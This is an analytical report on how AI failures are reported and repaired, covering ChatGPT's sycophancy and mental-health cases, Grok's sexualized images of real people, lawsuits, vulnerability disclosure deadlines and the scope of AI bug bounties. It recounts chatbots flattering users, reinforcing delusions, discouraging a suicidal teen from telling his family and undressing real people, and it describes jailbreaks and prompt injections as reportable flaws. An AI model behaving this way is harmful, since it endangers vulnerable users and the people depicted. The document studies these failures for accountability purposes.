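OpenAI had received private warnings of a more serious problem before the flattering update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025, Altman and other executives received a run of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to a few colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this put the new behavior "on our radar". At the time, the company's investigators were looking for other problems, such as fraud and foreign influence operations.

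The press began covering the subject seriously that summer. In June the New York Times described people whom ChatGPT had drawn into conspiracy theories and delusions. ChatGPT had told one man to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication and to take more ketamine. By November the newspaper had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. One of those who died was Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life in April. ChatGPT had sometimes suggested that he call a crisis line, but it had also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended.

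In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which gave less validation and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October it announced an update meant to recognize distress better and calm conversations down. Other safeguards from that year include reminders to take breaks, a search for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and alerts to parents whose children indicate that they plan to hurt themselves. GPT-5 came about five months after the emails, while the first attempt to fix HH came two days after its release.

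Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested whether GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o. They instructed another AI model to play a troubled or conspiratorial user, starting from 14 different opening messages on subjects such as vaccine plots and delusions of grandeur. Research assistants copied the messages by hand into the ordinary ChatGPT website, because that is what the public uses. The team then repeated the exercise through the API, the connection that programmers use and on which most tests rely. This produced 56 conversations of 20 turns each across the two models. Two research assistants graded every reply for four kinds of bad behavior, such as flattery and reinforcing a delusion, and four kinds of good behavior, such as pushing back and referring the user to outside help.

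On the website, GPT-4o produced about three times as much bad behavior per turn as GPT-5, after weighting for intensity. GPT-5's referrals were also better timed. GPT-4o suggested outside help most often around the fourth turn and less and less after that, whereas GPT-5 suggested it more often as the conversation went on. But GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of flattery per turn and showed only slightly more good behavior than GPT-4o. In one conversation, the simulated user claimed to be in an ambulance and then in the hospital, apparently while still typing, and GPT-5 responded as if this were true.

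The exact ratio could easily be off, because there were only 14 conversations for each model on the website and the graders agreed only moderately. However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. The psychiatrists also found that it could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation, which is where Brooks had gotten into trouble. OpenAI said it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. Georgetown Law (2025) complained in November that OpenAI had published its progress figures without a detailed method and with a warning that future measurements might not be comparable.

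Kirgis and colleagues link the improvement to a period of intense backlash that included major lawsuits. Its timing fits a response to press coverage better than a response to the best-known lawsuit, which Raine's parents filed against OpenAI in late August, nearly three weeks after GPT-5 came out. In June, the company's head of safety systems had already told employees about work to protect vulnerable users. OpenAI had also learned from its own research with MIT, which found that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The lawsuit may have had more influence on what OpenAI did afterward. After it was filed, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

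### Lawsuits as a channel

A lawsuit can reveal failures that don't fit in a social media post, because the plaintiffs may have the complete chat history and their lawyers have a reason to read all of it. Court filings can also draw attention to how a company tested its product. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, relied on the Raines' complaint in arguing that OpenAI had tested GPT-5 inadequately for the behaviors at issue.

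The channel is also slow and very selective. Someone must suffer an injury that a court can recognize, know that a chatbot was involved, keep or recover the messages, and find a lawyer. A death meets these conditions more often than a year of worsening loneliness does. Raine's parents took about four months to file, which is quick for a lawsuit but long compared with the time a chatbot model stays in use.

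Many more people have sued since. In November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful death suits. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes a father's claim over the death of his 15-year-old son as one of 33 coordinated lawsuits against the company. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three new cases on one day in October. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight states also filed suits that week.

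The number of suits is weak evidence of how common the harm is. The eight states coordinated their complaints, hired the same lawyers and used large identical passages, so the eight filings may tell a developer no more about what is wrong than a single report would. Many of the allegations are similar to claims that states had recently settled with Meta. Lawyers prefer theories that have worked before, so they are more likely to sue over AI harms that resemble those of social media. It is still unclear whether the suits will force any repair, because the families are only now learning whether a court can hold the developer responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

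### The protest that brought GPT-4o back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were upset. They found the new model cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers.

Kirgis and colleagues ran their website tests on paid accounts where both models were available, so their comparison also roughly measures what the protest restored. Users who switched back chose the model that showed about three times as much bad behavior in conversations about delusions and conspiracies. Some of the people most attached to it may have been among those at greatest risk, though nobody has shown how much the two groups overlapped.

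Still, the protesters had a point. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) argue in *FIGS* that a chatbot can fail by being cold as well as by giving in. Their example is a flat-earth believer whose friends have just humiliated him. A good reply tells him that the earth is round and acknowledges that the experience hurt. If a test measured only flattery, a model that just lectured him on physics would look like an improvement.

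OpenAI made further concessions that fall. In October, Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT be friendlier again. Customers could soon choose among personalities. Public pressure kept GPT-4o, a less safe model, in ChatGPT for about six months, until February 2026.

### Grok's sexualized images

News outlets reported that Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, was making sexualized images of women long before X restricted it. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that users were replying to women's photos by asking Grok to remove their clothes, and that Grok was posting pictures of the women in underwear or bikinis. In August, The Verge found that Grok's new video tool made topless clips of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. Neither report led to a lasting restriction.

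In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit other people's pictures with Grok, and many users began making images that undressed real people, some of them children. Reuters counted 102 public requests to put someone in a bikini during a ten-minute period on January 2, 2026, and Grok fully carried out at least 21 of them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample of images that Grok had made about three million sexualized pictures in 11 days.

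On January 9, X first limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. Subscribers could still edit women's pictures, and other routes to the tool stayed open. On January 14, X announced that it would block all users, including subscribers, from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, the British communications regulator had opened an investigation, and California's attorney general was announcing another.

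Reuters tested the restrictions and reported the results in early February. Its journalists uploaded photos of themselves and colleagues and told Grok that the people in them had not consented. In the first round, Grok still produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests. The restrictions had worked better on Grok's public X account, which had stopped producing such images in large numbers, than in private, where the chatbot still made them.

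### Who responds after an incident

These cases are famous, so they are a poor basis for generalizing. Richards and colleagues, who found few official responses in the AI Incident Database, also examined which kinds of incidents drew any response. They coded every incident by whether its developer and deployer (the organization using the system) were known and whether the two were the same. Two of the researchers also sorted the victims into eight groups, such as users, employees, organizations and the general public, and checked each other's work. They then read all 638 reports on the incidents with a tagged response, and compared similar incidents with and without one.

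Incidents were less likely to get a response when the same company was publicly known to have built and run the system. Such cases made up 45 percent of all incidents but only 33 percent of those with a response. Cases in which neither the developer nor the deployer was known made up 9.4 percent of incidents and 29 percent of those with a response.

This is because the editors tagged other people's reactions as well as companies' statements. In the cases with no known company, most of which involved deepfakes, the responses came from victims, parents, schools and legislators. After students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated fake nude pictures of their classmates, parents organized, the police investigated, and members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images. The editors tagged 21 responses to the incident, which document much outcry and some progress toward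 a law, but no change to the software that made the pictures.

Richards and colleagues also suspect that the victim's standing matters. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, but it opened an official inquiry within a month of a later failure that harmed an organization. This comparison covers two incidents several years apart.

The study can't show whether louder outcry leads to more repairs, because it covered statements rather than repairs and had no reliable measure of loudness. The researchers decided against using the number of news reports per incident because a few contributors had submitted many of them. One said they stopped adding articles about an incident when new ones were no longer interesting or when they ran out of time.

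### Whether the outcry caused the repairs

The chatbot cases include more detail on timing. The earliest warning listed for Grok and AI Overviews is the earliest public one, but the companies may have had earlier private warnings that were never disclosed.

| Case | Earliest known warning | Main outcry | Repair | Later tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | May 2024, screenshots | May 2024 | Announced May 30, 2024 | Glue advice reappeared in June |
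| Flattery in GPT-4o | Testers' doubts before the release | April 25–27, 2025 | New prompt April 27, rollback April 28–29 | Restored version was also sycophantic |
| Delusion and self-harm | Emails in March 2025 | Summer 2025 | GPT-5 in August 2025, more safeguards by fall | Less harmful, still flattering |
| Grok's sexualized images | Press report in May 2025 | Late December 2025 to January 2026 | Restrictions on January 9 and 14, 2026 | Public flood ended, private requests still worked |
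| Removal of GPT-4o | Not known | August 2025 | GPT-4o restored within days | Worse than GPT-5 on delusions |

In every case the main repair came during or after the outcry. For the flattering update, the timing is fairly persuasive evidence that the outcry prompted the repair. OpenAI had released the model despite testers' doubts, then reversed itself after a weekend of public ridicule. But OpenAI says it also monitored usage and private feedback that weekend, which could have led to the same decision without the ridicule.

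Severity doesn't explain why some failures were fixed faster than others. Excessive praise for a cereal cafe is a much smaller harm than a psychotic episode, yet OpenAI dealt with it far sooner. Ease of repair, which Dai and colleagues consider the obvious reason, explains these two cases better. But it doesn't explain the Grok case, because X could presumably have limited the image tool in May as quickly as it did in January.

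Legal threat fits the Grok case well, since governments were blocking the service or opening investigations in the same week that X acted. But the outcry probably helped to bring the governments in. If so, the choice between outcry and law as the cause of the repair is somewhat artificial, because the outcry worked through the law. The articles of May and August 2025 suggest that smaller-scale publicity without government pressure was not enough.

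The return of GPT-4o is the clearest evidence that outcry can change a developer's decision, because the other explanations are mostly ruled out. No regulator was demanding the old model, and the safety argument was against bringing it back. Restoring it was easy, but that explains only how OpenAI could do it so fast. The remaining explanation is pressure from customers, some of whom were paying. Outcry and lost revenue are hard to separate here, and a company may listen to complaints mainly because they predict cancellations.

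A bigger problem, as with the incident databases, is that quiet repairs rarely become public. Suppose a developer learns of 1,000 failures in a year and repairs 80 percent of them, whether or not they caused an outcry. If 20 of the failures cause an outcry, the public will see 16 repairs, all following an outcry, and miss the other 784. Someone following the news would think that public complaints made repairs much more likely, though in this example they make no difference. To measure the effect, researchers would need the repair rate among failures that caused no outcry, which only the companies know.

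Companies' own reports won't necessarily fill the gap. In a post quoted by Santa Clara University, Adler warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that makes them look good.

Kirgis and colleagues may have recorded one such repair by accident. They compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 through the API with results from the same 14 opening messages in mid-August. The model had shown roughly ten times as much bad behavior as good in August. In October the proportions were reversed, though the model's name had not changed. OpenAI's announced October update may explain some of the difference. Without the earlier measurements, outsiders would not have known how large the change was.

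### What outcry favors

A screenshot can show a failure that takes one question and one answer, as with the glue, the cereal cafe and the bikini pictures. Readers could try the same requests themselves within a minute. This simplicity also helps engineers reproduce the fault and confirm that it is gone. The failures that spread best are therefore often the easier ones to repair, so outcry would look effective even if companies ignored it and did the easy work first.

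Brooks's conversation with the chatbot was about a million words long. The harm came from three weeks of messages, any one of which might look merely enthusiastic. The case became widely known because a newspaper had the time to read the transcript. Most people in his position would not have a reporter looking into their case, and they would not recognize a problem to report while they were still deluded.

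Public outcry also seems better at removing bad behavior than at adding good behavior. GPT-5 flattered users less than GPT-4o did, but it redirected conversations and challenged what users said only slightly more. This may be because people are unlikely to post screenshots of a chatbot failing to object. The difference could also have a technical cause, and the tests don't show which explanation is right.

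Repairs made after public outcry may not last, because the commercial reasons for the original behavior usually remain after attention moves on. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year. One argument for releasing HH in April had been that people tended to return daily.

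Sycophancy has also proved hard to train away. Pulipaka and colleagues note that even carefully filtered training data can produce a sycophantic model. In September 2026 they published tests of eight widely used models in ten-turn conversations with a simulated user who repeated requests, mentioned personal experience or pushed back. The models tended to give in under sustained pressure, and they became cold and dismissive when told to put accuracy first. The researchers favored scenarios that an earlier model had failed, so the tests are harder than everyday use. But OpenAI's users had complained about the same two faults, flattery in April 2025 and coldness that August.

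## How disclosure affects repairs in software security

Only AI companies know how often they fix failures that caused no outcry. Outsiders know more about repairs in software security, because researchers who find a vulnerability often record when they told the software's maker (the vendor) and when the details became public. They also often record when the vendor released a patch, an update that fixes the flaw. Outsiders can use these dates to study whether the reporting channel changes how quickly vendors fix flaws.

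### Three ways to disclose a vulnerability

A researcher who finds a security flaw can report it only to the vendor and let the vendor decide when, if ever, to publish the details. A vendor has little reason to hurry if nobody else knows about the flaw. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, says in its policy FAQ that its researchers had let vendors set the timing for more than a decade, and that many fixes took over six months and some never came. Supporters of private reporting, however, argue that publishing a flaw before a patch exists helps attackers.

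Immediate publication warns users, so they can switch off the software or find a way around the flaw. It also puts the most pressure on the vendor. However, attackers learn about the flaw at the same time, and users may have no defense until a patch is ready.

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher tells the vendor about a flaw privately and publishes the details after it is fixed or a deadline passes. The prospect of publication gives the vendor a reason to fix the flaw quickly, and most flaws stay secret until there is a patch.

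People disagree about how long the deadline should be. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models the choice mathematically. In the model, a public body decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and a vendor decides when to release the patch. The vendor pays the full cost of working faster but bears only part of the losses that attacks cause its users, so it tends to patch later than would be best for society. A shorter period of secrecy makes delay more expensive for the vendor, but if the period is too short, the flaw becomes public before anyone can fix it. The best length therefore depends on how strongly vendors respond to publication, which the model can't determine.

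### Patch times with and without publication

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) measured how disclosure affects the speed of repairs in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They studied vulnerabilities from the early 2000s recorded by SecurityFocus, a security website, and by CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that passes private reports to vendors and later publishes them. Once a vulnerability was public, a vendor that hadn't yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. For example, an increase in the daily chance from 1 percent to 2.5 percent would cut the average wait for a patch from 100 days to 40.

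Simply comparing the average patch times of flaws that researchers published and flaws they reported privately would have been misleading, because the two groups may differ in severity. Flaws that take longer to fix also have more time to become public, so the published group contains a disproportionate share of them.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, handles the slow cases by following each flaw day by day. If a flaw stays secret for 45 days, then becomes public and is patched on day 60, the analysis counts 45 secret days without a patch and 15 public days that ended in one. The model also includes each flaw's severity score and facts about the vendor, so that it compares similar cases.

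These adjustments matter a lot. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post reanalyzing data from the study covering 2001 to 2003, found that published vulnerabilities went unpatched for longer than private ones. The post suggests that researchers tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fixed those first. This is plausible, but the post's regression doesn't confirm it, because the post appears to mistake a faster patching rate for a slower one.

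The result also depends on the quality of the severity score. If researchers were more likely to publish flaws that were easy to fix, or that attackers were already using, the model could overstate how much publication sped up repairs. In a second survival analysis, *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) found that vendors were quicker to patch flaws that let attackers read or alter data than flaws that let them knock a service offline. Vendors also reacted faster under pressure from legislation.

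### Project Zero's 90-day deadline

Project Zero has published figures on how vendors respond to a fixed deadline. It long gave vendors 90 days to release a patch, and from February 2015 it allowed 14 more if a patch was imminent. Google (2015) reported that 85 percent of the first 154 bugs that vendors fixed were patched within 90 days, a figure that excludes bugs not yet fixed. As of July 2025, of the 1,927 vulnerabilities reported since the extension became available, vendors had fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 during the extra 14. Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch.

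Schoen (2022), a member of the team, broke down repair times by vendor. The table covers bugs that vendors had fixed by early 2022, grouped by the year they were reported.

| Vendor | Bugs reported in 2019 | Average days to fix | Bugs reported in 2021 | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 61 | 71 | 11 | 64 |
| Microsoft | 46 | 85 | 16 | 76 |
| Google | 26 | 49 | 17 | 53 |
| Linux | 12 | 32 | 5 | 15 |
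| Others | 54 | 63 | 14 | 29 |
| All | 199 | 67 | 63 | 52 |

The overall average fell by about 15 days, but roughly half of that drop came from "others", a mixed group of smaller vendors and open-source projects. Schoen warns that this group's improvement may only reflect a change in which products Project Zero examined. Apple and Microsoft improved less, and Google got slightly slower.

Severity is less of a problem here than in the study by Arora and colleagues. Project Zero reports only flaws with substantial severity and gives nearly all of them the same deadline, so severity doesn't determine which ones it threatens to publish. But this also leaves no comparison group without a deadline. Schoen acknowledges that vendors may act faster on the team's reports because they trust the source as well as because of the threat. Project Zero also sends detailed technical descriptions and often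 suggests a patch, which would help even without a deadline.

Project Zero says one vendor became 40 percent faster at responding to reports about the same product over seven years, and another began releasing security updates twice as often. Keeping the product the same removes one source of error, but Project Zero chose these examples, and the vendors may have had other reasons to improve.

Some of the speed may come from delaying other repairs. Project Zero says that some vendors have put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline. Suppose a vendor has 20 flaws waiting and can fix ten a month. A deadline on ten of them will get those ten fixed this month, but it won't increase the total. If the other ten are more dangerous, the vendor's users are worse off. But a vendor that releases security updates twice as often may be able to fix more flaws overall.

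This is good evidence that a reporting channel can change which flaws get fixed first, but weaker evidence that deadlines increase the total number of repairs. Project Zero responds that more researchers should set deadlines, so that vendors have to invest in fixing all important flaws and rank them by impact.

Writing a patch often takes less time than getting it to users. Schoen found that fixes for WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, appeared in the public source code an average of about 12 days after the report, but took another 61 days to reach users. Attackers could study the fix during those two months. Project Zero therefore counts a flaw as fixed only when users can get the patch.

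### Why deadlines are getting shorter

Fixes take longer to reach users when one company's product contains another's code. A chipmaker may fix a driver months before a phone maker passes the fix on to its customers. Willis (2025) calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". To shorten it, Project Zero began announcing some information within about a week of reporting a flaw. It named the vendor and product and gave the date the deadline would expire, but kept the technical details secret.

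AI has since weakened the case for long periods of secrecy. In *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), Project Zero explains that language models help attackers find the same flaws sooner and work out an attack from a patch almost immediately. The team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year. Since November 2026 it has published each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

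Vendors told Project Zero that a very short deadline could make them fix the flaws it reported before more severe ones, and that companies unable to meet the deadline might stop trying. For these reasons, the team is shortening its deadline gradually, but it still refuses to set deadlines by severity. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage an attack would do, not whether attackers will find the flaw.

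Anthropic, which uses its AI models to search for flaws in other people's software, does vary its disclosure deadlines by severity. According to *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), it will publish high-severity and critical flaws after 30 days and all others after 45, starting with reports made in January 2027. Under its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it will generally accept the severity rating of the maintainer, the person or group responsible for the software, so a maintainer could gain 15 days by rating a flaw below high severity.

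Someone also has to enforce a deadline, and the recipients need time to do the work. When Anthropic announced the change, it acknowledged that some of its most serious reports had passed the old 90-day deadline without being published, and it gave those maintainers another 30 days. Its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) shows that by November 2 it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities, or about 12 percent. This rate isn't directly comparable with Project Zero's record, because many of the reports may have been recent and Anthropic may not know about every patch. But the number of reports probably contributes to the low rate, since volunteers maintain many open-source projects.

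In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic says that its models had found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities, but people had been able to review only about 6,000. When automated findings go straight to maintainers, the maintainers have to check them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe vulnerabilities.

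Some open-source developers no longer hold fixes back under embargo. In the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, which Ruano Rincón (2026) joined, the developer Willy Tarreau described releasing fixes right away and leaving unnecessary details out of the accompanying notes. He had predicted "the death of embargoes" months earlier.

### Bias in vulnerability counts

Studies of patch times can include only flaws that someone found and recorded. *Buying Into the Bias* (Christey and Martin, 2013) describes how those records become distorted. Christey and Martin helped run two large vulnerability databases, including Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the standard public list, whose entries are also called CVEs.

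Researchers choose which software to examine and which kinds of flaws to look for. In August 2008, one researcher with a simple but effective method caused a spike in reports of a single type of flaw, which involves files that redirect a program to other files. Someone who saw only the totals might have thought programmers had suddenly become careless. Database editors also make choices, since they can't follow every source, and they have particular difficulty with reports in other languages.

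Many findings never become public. Christey and Martin mention a researcher who had published many flaws in industrial control systems but then began keeping later findings private to give a new business an advantage. The number of published flaws could fall after such a decision even if the systems were no safer.

The number of flaws a database lists also depends on its counting rules. One database may give ten related flaws a single entry while another gives each its own, a problem that Christey and Martin call abstraction bias. Editors of the AI Incident Database face the same choice when they decide whether a repeated failure is a new incident or a variant of an old one.

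Severity scores also contain errors. When a report is too vague to show what an attacker could do, analysts often score the flaw for the worst possible impact. A poorly described flaw can therefore look more dangerous than one a researcher has studied carefully.

AI has greatly increased the effect of search effort. Epoch AI, a research group, tracked severe vulnerabilities reported by 21 well-known organizations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. In June 2026, after AI-assisted searching had begun, the monthly number reached about 3.5 times the previous record. People probably found flaws that had been there for years, since the software is unlikely to have become that much worse in a few months.

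Most of these discoveries may never lead to an attack. VulnCheck, a security company, identified 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic and found that attackers were known to have exploited two of them, less than 0.5%. This rate doesn't apply to all published vulnerabilities, because many of the 442 are recent, researchers found them before attackers had used them, and some attacks go unnoticed. Still, a company that judged its safety by the number of CVEs would give a flaw with no known attack the same weight as one that attackers had exploited. Severity scores wouldn't solve this, because they mostly measure what an attack could do, not how likely anyone is to attempt it.

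### Applying the evidence to AI

Security researchers can often check a patch by running the same attack again. AI models behave probabilistically, meaning that the same request can produce a harmful answer once and a harmless one the next time, so checking a repair takes many more tests. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot that sometimes recommends a double dose does so in one of every 1,000 long conversations. If the failure rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* conversations is:

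(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a flaw causes a failure in one of every 1,000 conversations and the developer changes nothing, a test of 100 conversations would still find no failures about 90 percent of the time. A tester would need about 3,000 conversations without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate had fallen below one in 1,000. The developer and the person who reported the flaw could also disagree about whether halving the rate counts as a fix.

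Project Zero already has a milder version of this problem with code that runs on a vendor's servers, where outsiders can't inspect it. Silvanovich says the team often had to contact vendors several times to agree on whether a bug had been fixed. Under the new policy, the publication date no longer depends on the answer. A similar rule would probably suit AI better than one that requires both sides to agree that a repair is complete.

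Getting a repair to users can be easier with AI than with ordinary software. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update, it restored the older model in about a day, and users didn't have to install anything. However, engineers usually can't correct a model's behavior by changing one line of code, and retraining the model may make it worse at something else. Many models also run inside other companies' products through an API, and those products may not get a fix that the developer makes by adding instructions or a filter to its own chatbot. People who have downloaded a model can keep using the old version indefinitely. In these cases, the patch gap could be longer than the one Willis describes.

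A single jailbreak may work on models from several developers, so a researcher has to decide whom to tell. Telling only one developer leaves the others exposed when the details come out, but telling all of them makes a leak more likely. Project Zero has found that sharing reports under embargo can also slow down patches. Security teams faced this problem with Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws that affected processors from several manufacturers and were so hard to fix that Project Zero extended its deadline to 216 days. Anthropic's policy for flaws that affect many projects is to notify everyone concerned before publication. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, asks how long the period of secrecy should be when a jailbreak affects "every API consumer", a group too large to contact privately.

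The person harmed by an AI failure is often not the developer's customer. A company that depends on vulnerable software can demand a patch or switch to a competitor, but a rejected loan applicant can't cancel the lender's contract with the developer of its scoring model. The girls in Almendralejo had never used the app that produced the fake pictures. Ordinary software harms third parties too, as when criminals steal patients' records from a hospital. But if vendors respond to publication mainly because they fear losing customers, the effect that Arora and colleagues measured may be weaker for AI failures that harm people who aren't customers.

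The danger of publishing an unfixed flaw also varies more in AI than in other software. Project Zero argues that its reports give attackers little help, because a working attack usually requires considerable skill and several other flaws. A jailbreak may be a piece of text that anyone can copy, so publishing it early could do much more damage. But when a chatbot gives wrong advice about welfare benefits, the flaw causes harm without an attacker, and users who know about it can check the advice elsewhere, so there is little reason to keep it secret for 90 days or even 30.

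## What bug bounty programs accept and exclude

Bug bounty programs come from software security, and AI companies have since extended them to some failures of their models. The companies usually publish the rules, so outsiders can see what this channel accepts, as they rarely can with a customer service inbox.

### From submission to payment

Selection starts before anyone submits a report. Researchers read the rules, compare the rewards and decide which products to test. Someone who gets wrong advice about welfare benefits from a chatbot is unlikely to know the bounty program exists.

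A submission must first be within the program's scope, which is the set of products and types of flaw the company will consider. In 2023 OpenAI offered up to $20,000 for security flaws but asked researchers to report model safety problems through a separate form, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Google's rules (2023) excluded harms that people could already cause with other tools, such as getting the answer to a harmful question when that answer was already online.

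Reviewers then try to reproduce the flaw, usually from a proof of concept (a demonstration that others can repeat). *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI pays more for high-quality reports and that a reliable proof of concept helps its engineers develop a fix.

This step favors failures that researchers can reproduce reliably. The safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March requires attacks that hijack a user's AI agent to work at least 50 percent of the time. An attack that worked one time in ten would miss this threshold, even though an attacker who tried it on 20 people would have an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the threshold as far too high for a similar reason. It also notes that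 OpenAI's detailed rules allow less reliable attacks if their impact is high and the researcher can show that the result wasn't a fluke.

The threshold does make repairs easier to check. An attack that works half the time has only about a one in 1,000 chance of failing ten times in a row if the developer changes nothing. Ten failed attempts after a patch are therefore good evidence that the patch worked. Checking a fix for the pharmacy chatbot's rare double dose would take thousands of conversations.

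During triage, staff judge how severe the flaw is, find the team responsible and check whether the company already knows about it. Google's 2023 rules gave no reward for known issues. This suits a program meant to find new flaws, but it discards information about how many people each flaw affects. If 300 people find the same wrong answer, at most one of them gets paid, and the others have little reason to report anything next time.

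The last step is payment, and the amount depends on the flaw's severity and often on the product. Google's AI bounty pays a base reward of up to $20,000, or up to $30,000 with bonuses, for a flaw in one of its most important AI products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The same flaw in a less important product earns less. A company can also pay for a report without fixing the flaw, or reject a report and fix the flaw anyway.

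### The rules of 264 AI vendors

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, compared the reporting rules of 264 companies that build AI products. They took the companies from the market research firm Gartner's lists for nine product categories, then searched bounty platforms and company websites for each one's policy.

The researchers found no reporting channel for 96 of the companies, or 36 percent, not even an email address for security problems. Another 40 percent ran a bounty program, 16 percent had a formal policy for accepting reports without paying for them, and the rest gave only a contact. Model developers did best, with 8 percent lacking a channel. Among companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms, 68 percent lacked one, perhaps because attackers find those products harder to reach than a public chatbot.

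Only 48 companies, or 18 percent, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how many policies placed each of six common types of flaw in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user has no right to see | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a company's private model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model reads) | 10 | 4 |
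| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Companies were most willing to accept reports of flaws that would also count as security failures in ordinary software. Model extraction is specific to AI, but nine of the ten policies that mentioned it accepted it, probably because it threatens the company's intellectual property. Companies were much less willing to accept reports about what the model tells its user.

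A program can accept or exclude the same weakness depending on its effect. If an outsider's text makes an AI assistant send someone's private files to a stranger, the report concerns access to data, whereas similar text that only makes the assistant rude is a content issue. One policy that Piao and colleagues quote accepted a flaw only when the model's output changed a victim's account or data. Researchers therefore have a reason to look for such a consequence when they find a weakness, and one that only misinforms people is less likely to earn a bounty.

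The counts are small. The fourth row combines offensive or misleading answers with outputs that create a security problem, so its ten acceptances may overstate how many companies want reports of bad content. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. Piao and colleagues call 115 companies "silent", including Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI, but the company had patched a flaw that let attackers run code through a prompt injection. For 49 of the silent companies, the bounty platform had added AI categories to its submission form, so researchers could file a report without knowing whether the company would accept it.

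Companies that pay for AI flaws generally pay at least as much for them as for other flaws. Of 33 bounty programs with public prices, 20 used the same scale for AI and other flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less. No program paid more for an AI flaw than its top reward for a conventional one. Programs seem to keep out reports of bad content more by excluding them from scope than by paying less for them.

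The rules change often. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes at 46 companies by August 2025, more than half of them about scope or eligibility. The earliest they found was an exclusion that the travel site Tripadvisor adopted in December 2018. The bank Nubank described its exclusion of language-model applications as temporary. Piao and colleagues listed OpenAI among the companies that sent AI issues to an unpaid channel, but it has since opened its safety bounty.

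### The vendors' case for leaving content out

Companies gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight said the reports didn't show enough impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five said researchers couldn't reproduce the problem consistently, four considered the risk low and accepted it, and two said they couldn't patch the flaw. OpenAI gave this last reason in 2023, writing that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

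There is a serious argument for excluding false statements by language models from bug bounties. A conventional bounty works because a report identifies a flaw that an engineer can fix, and both sides can then check the fix. A language model makes false statements at some rate on almost every subject, so the developer learns little from one more example. Paying for examples could also get expensive. If OpenAI paid its minimum safety reward of $250 for every false statement, someone who reported 1,000 of them would be owed $250,000, and the model would be no easier to fix.

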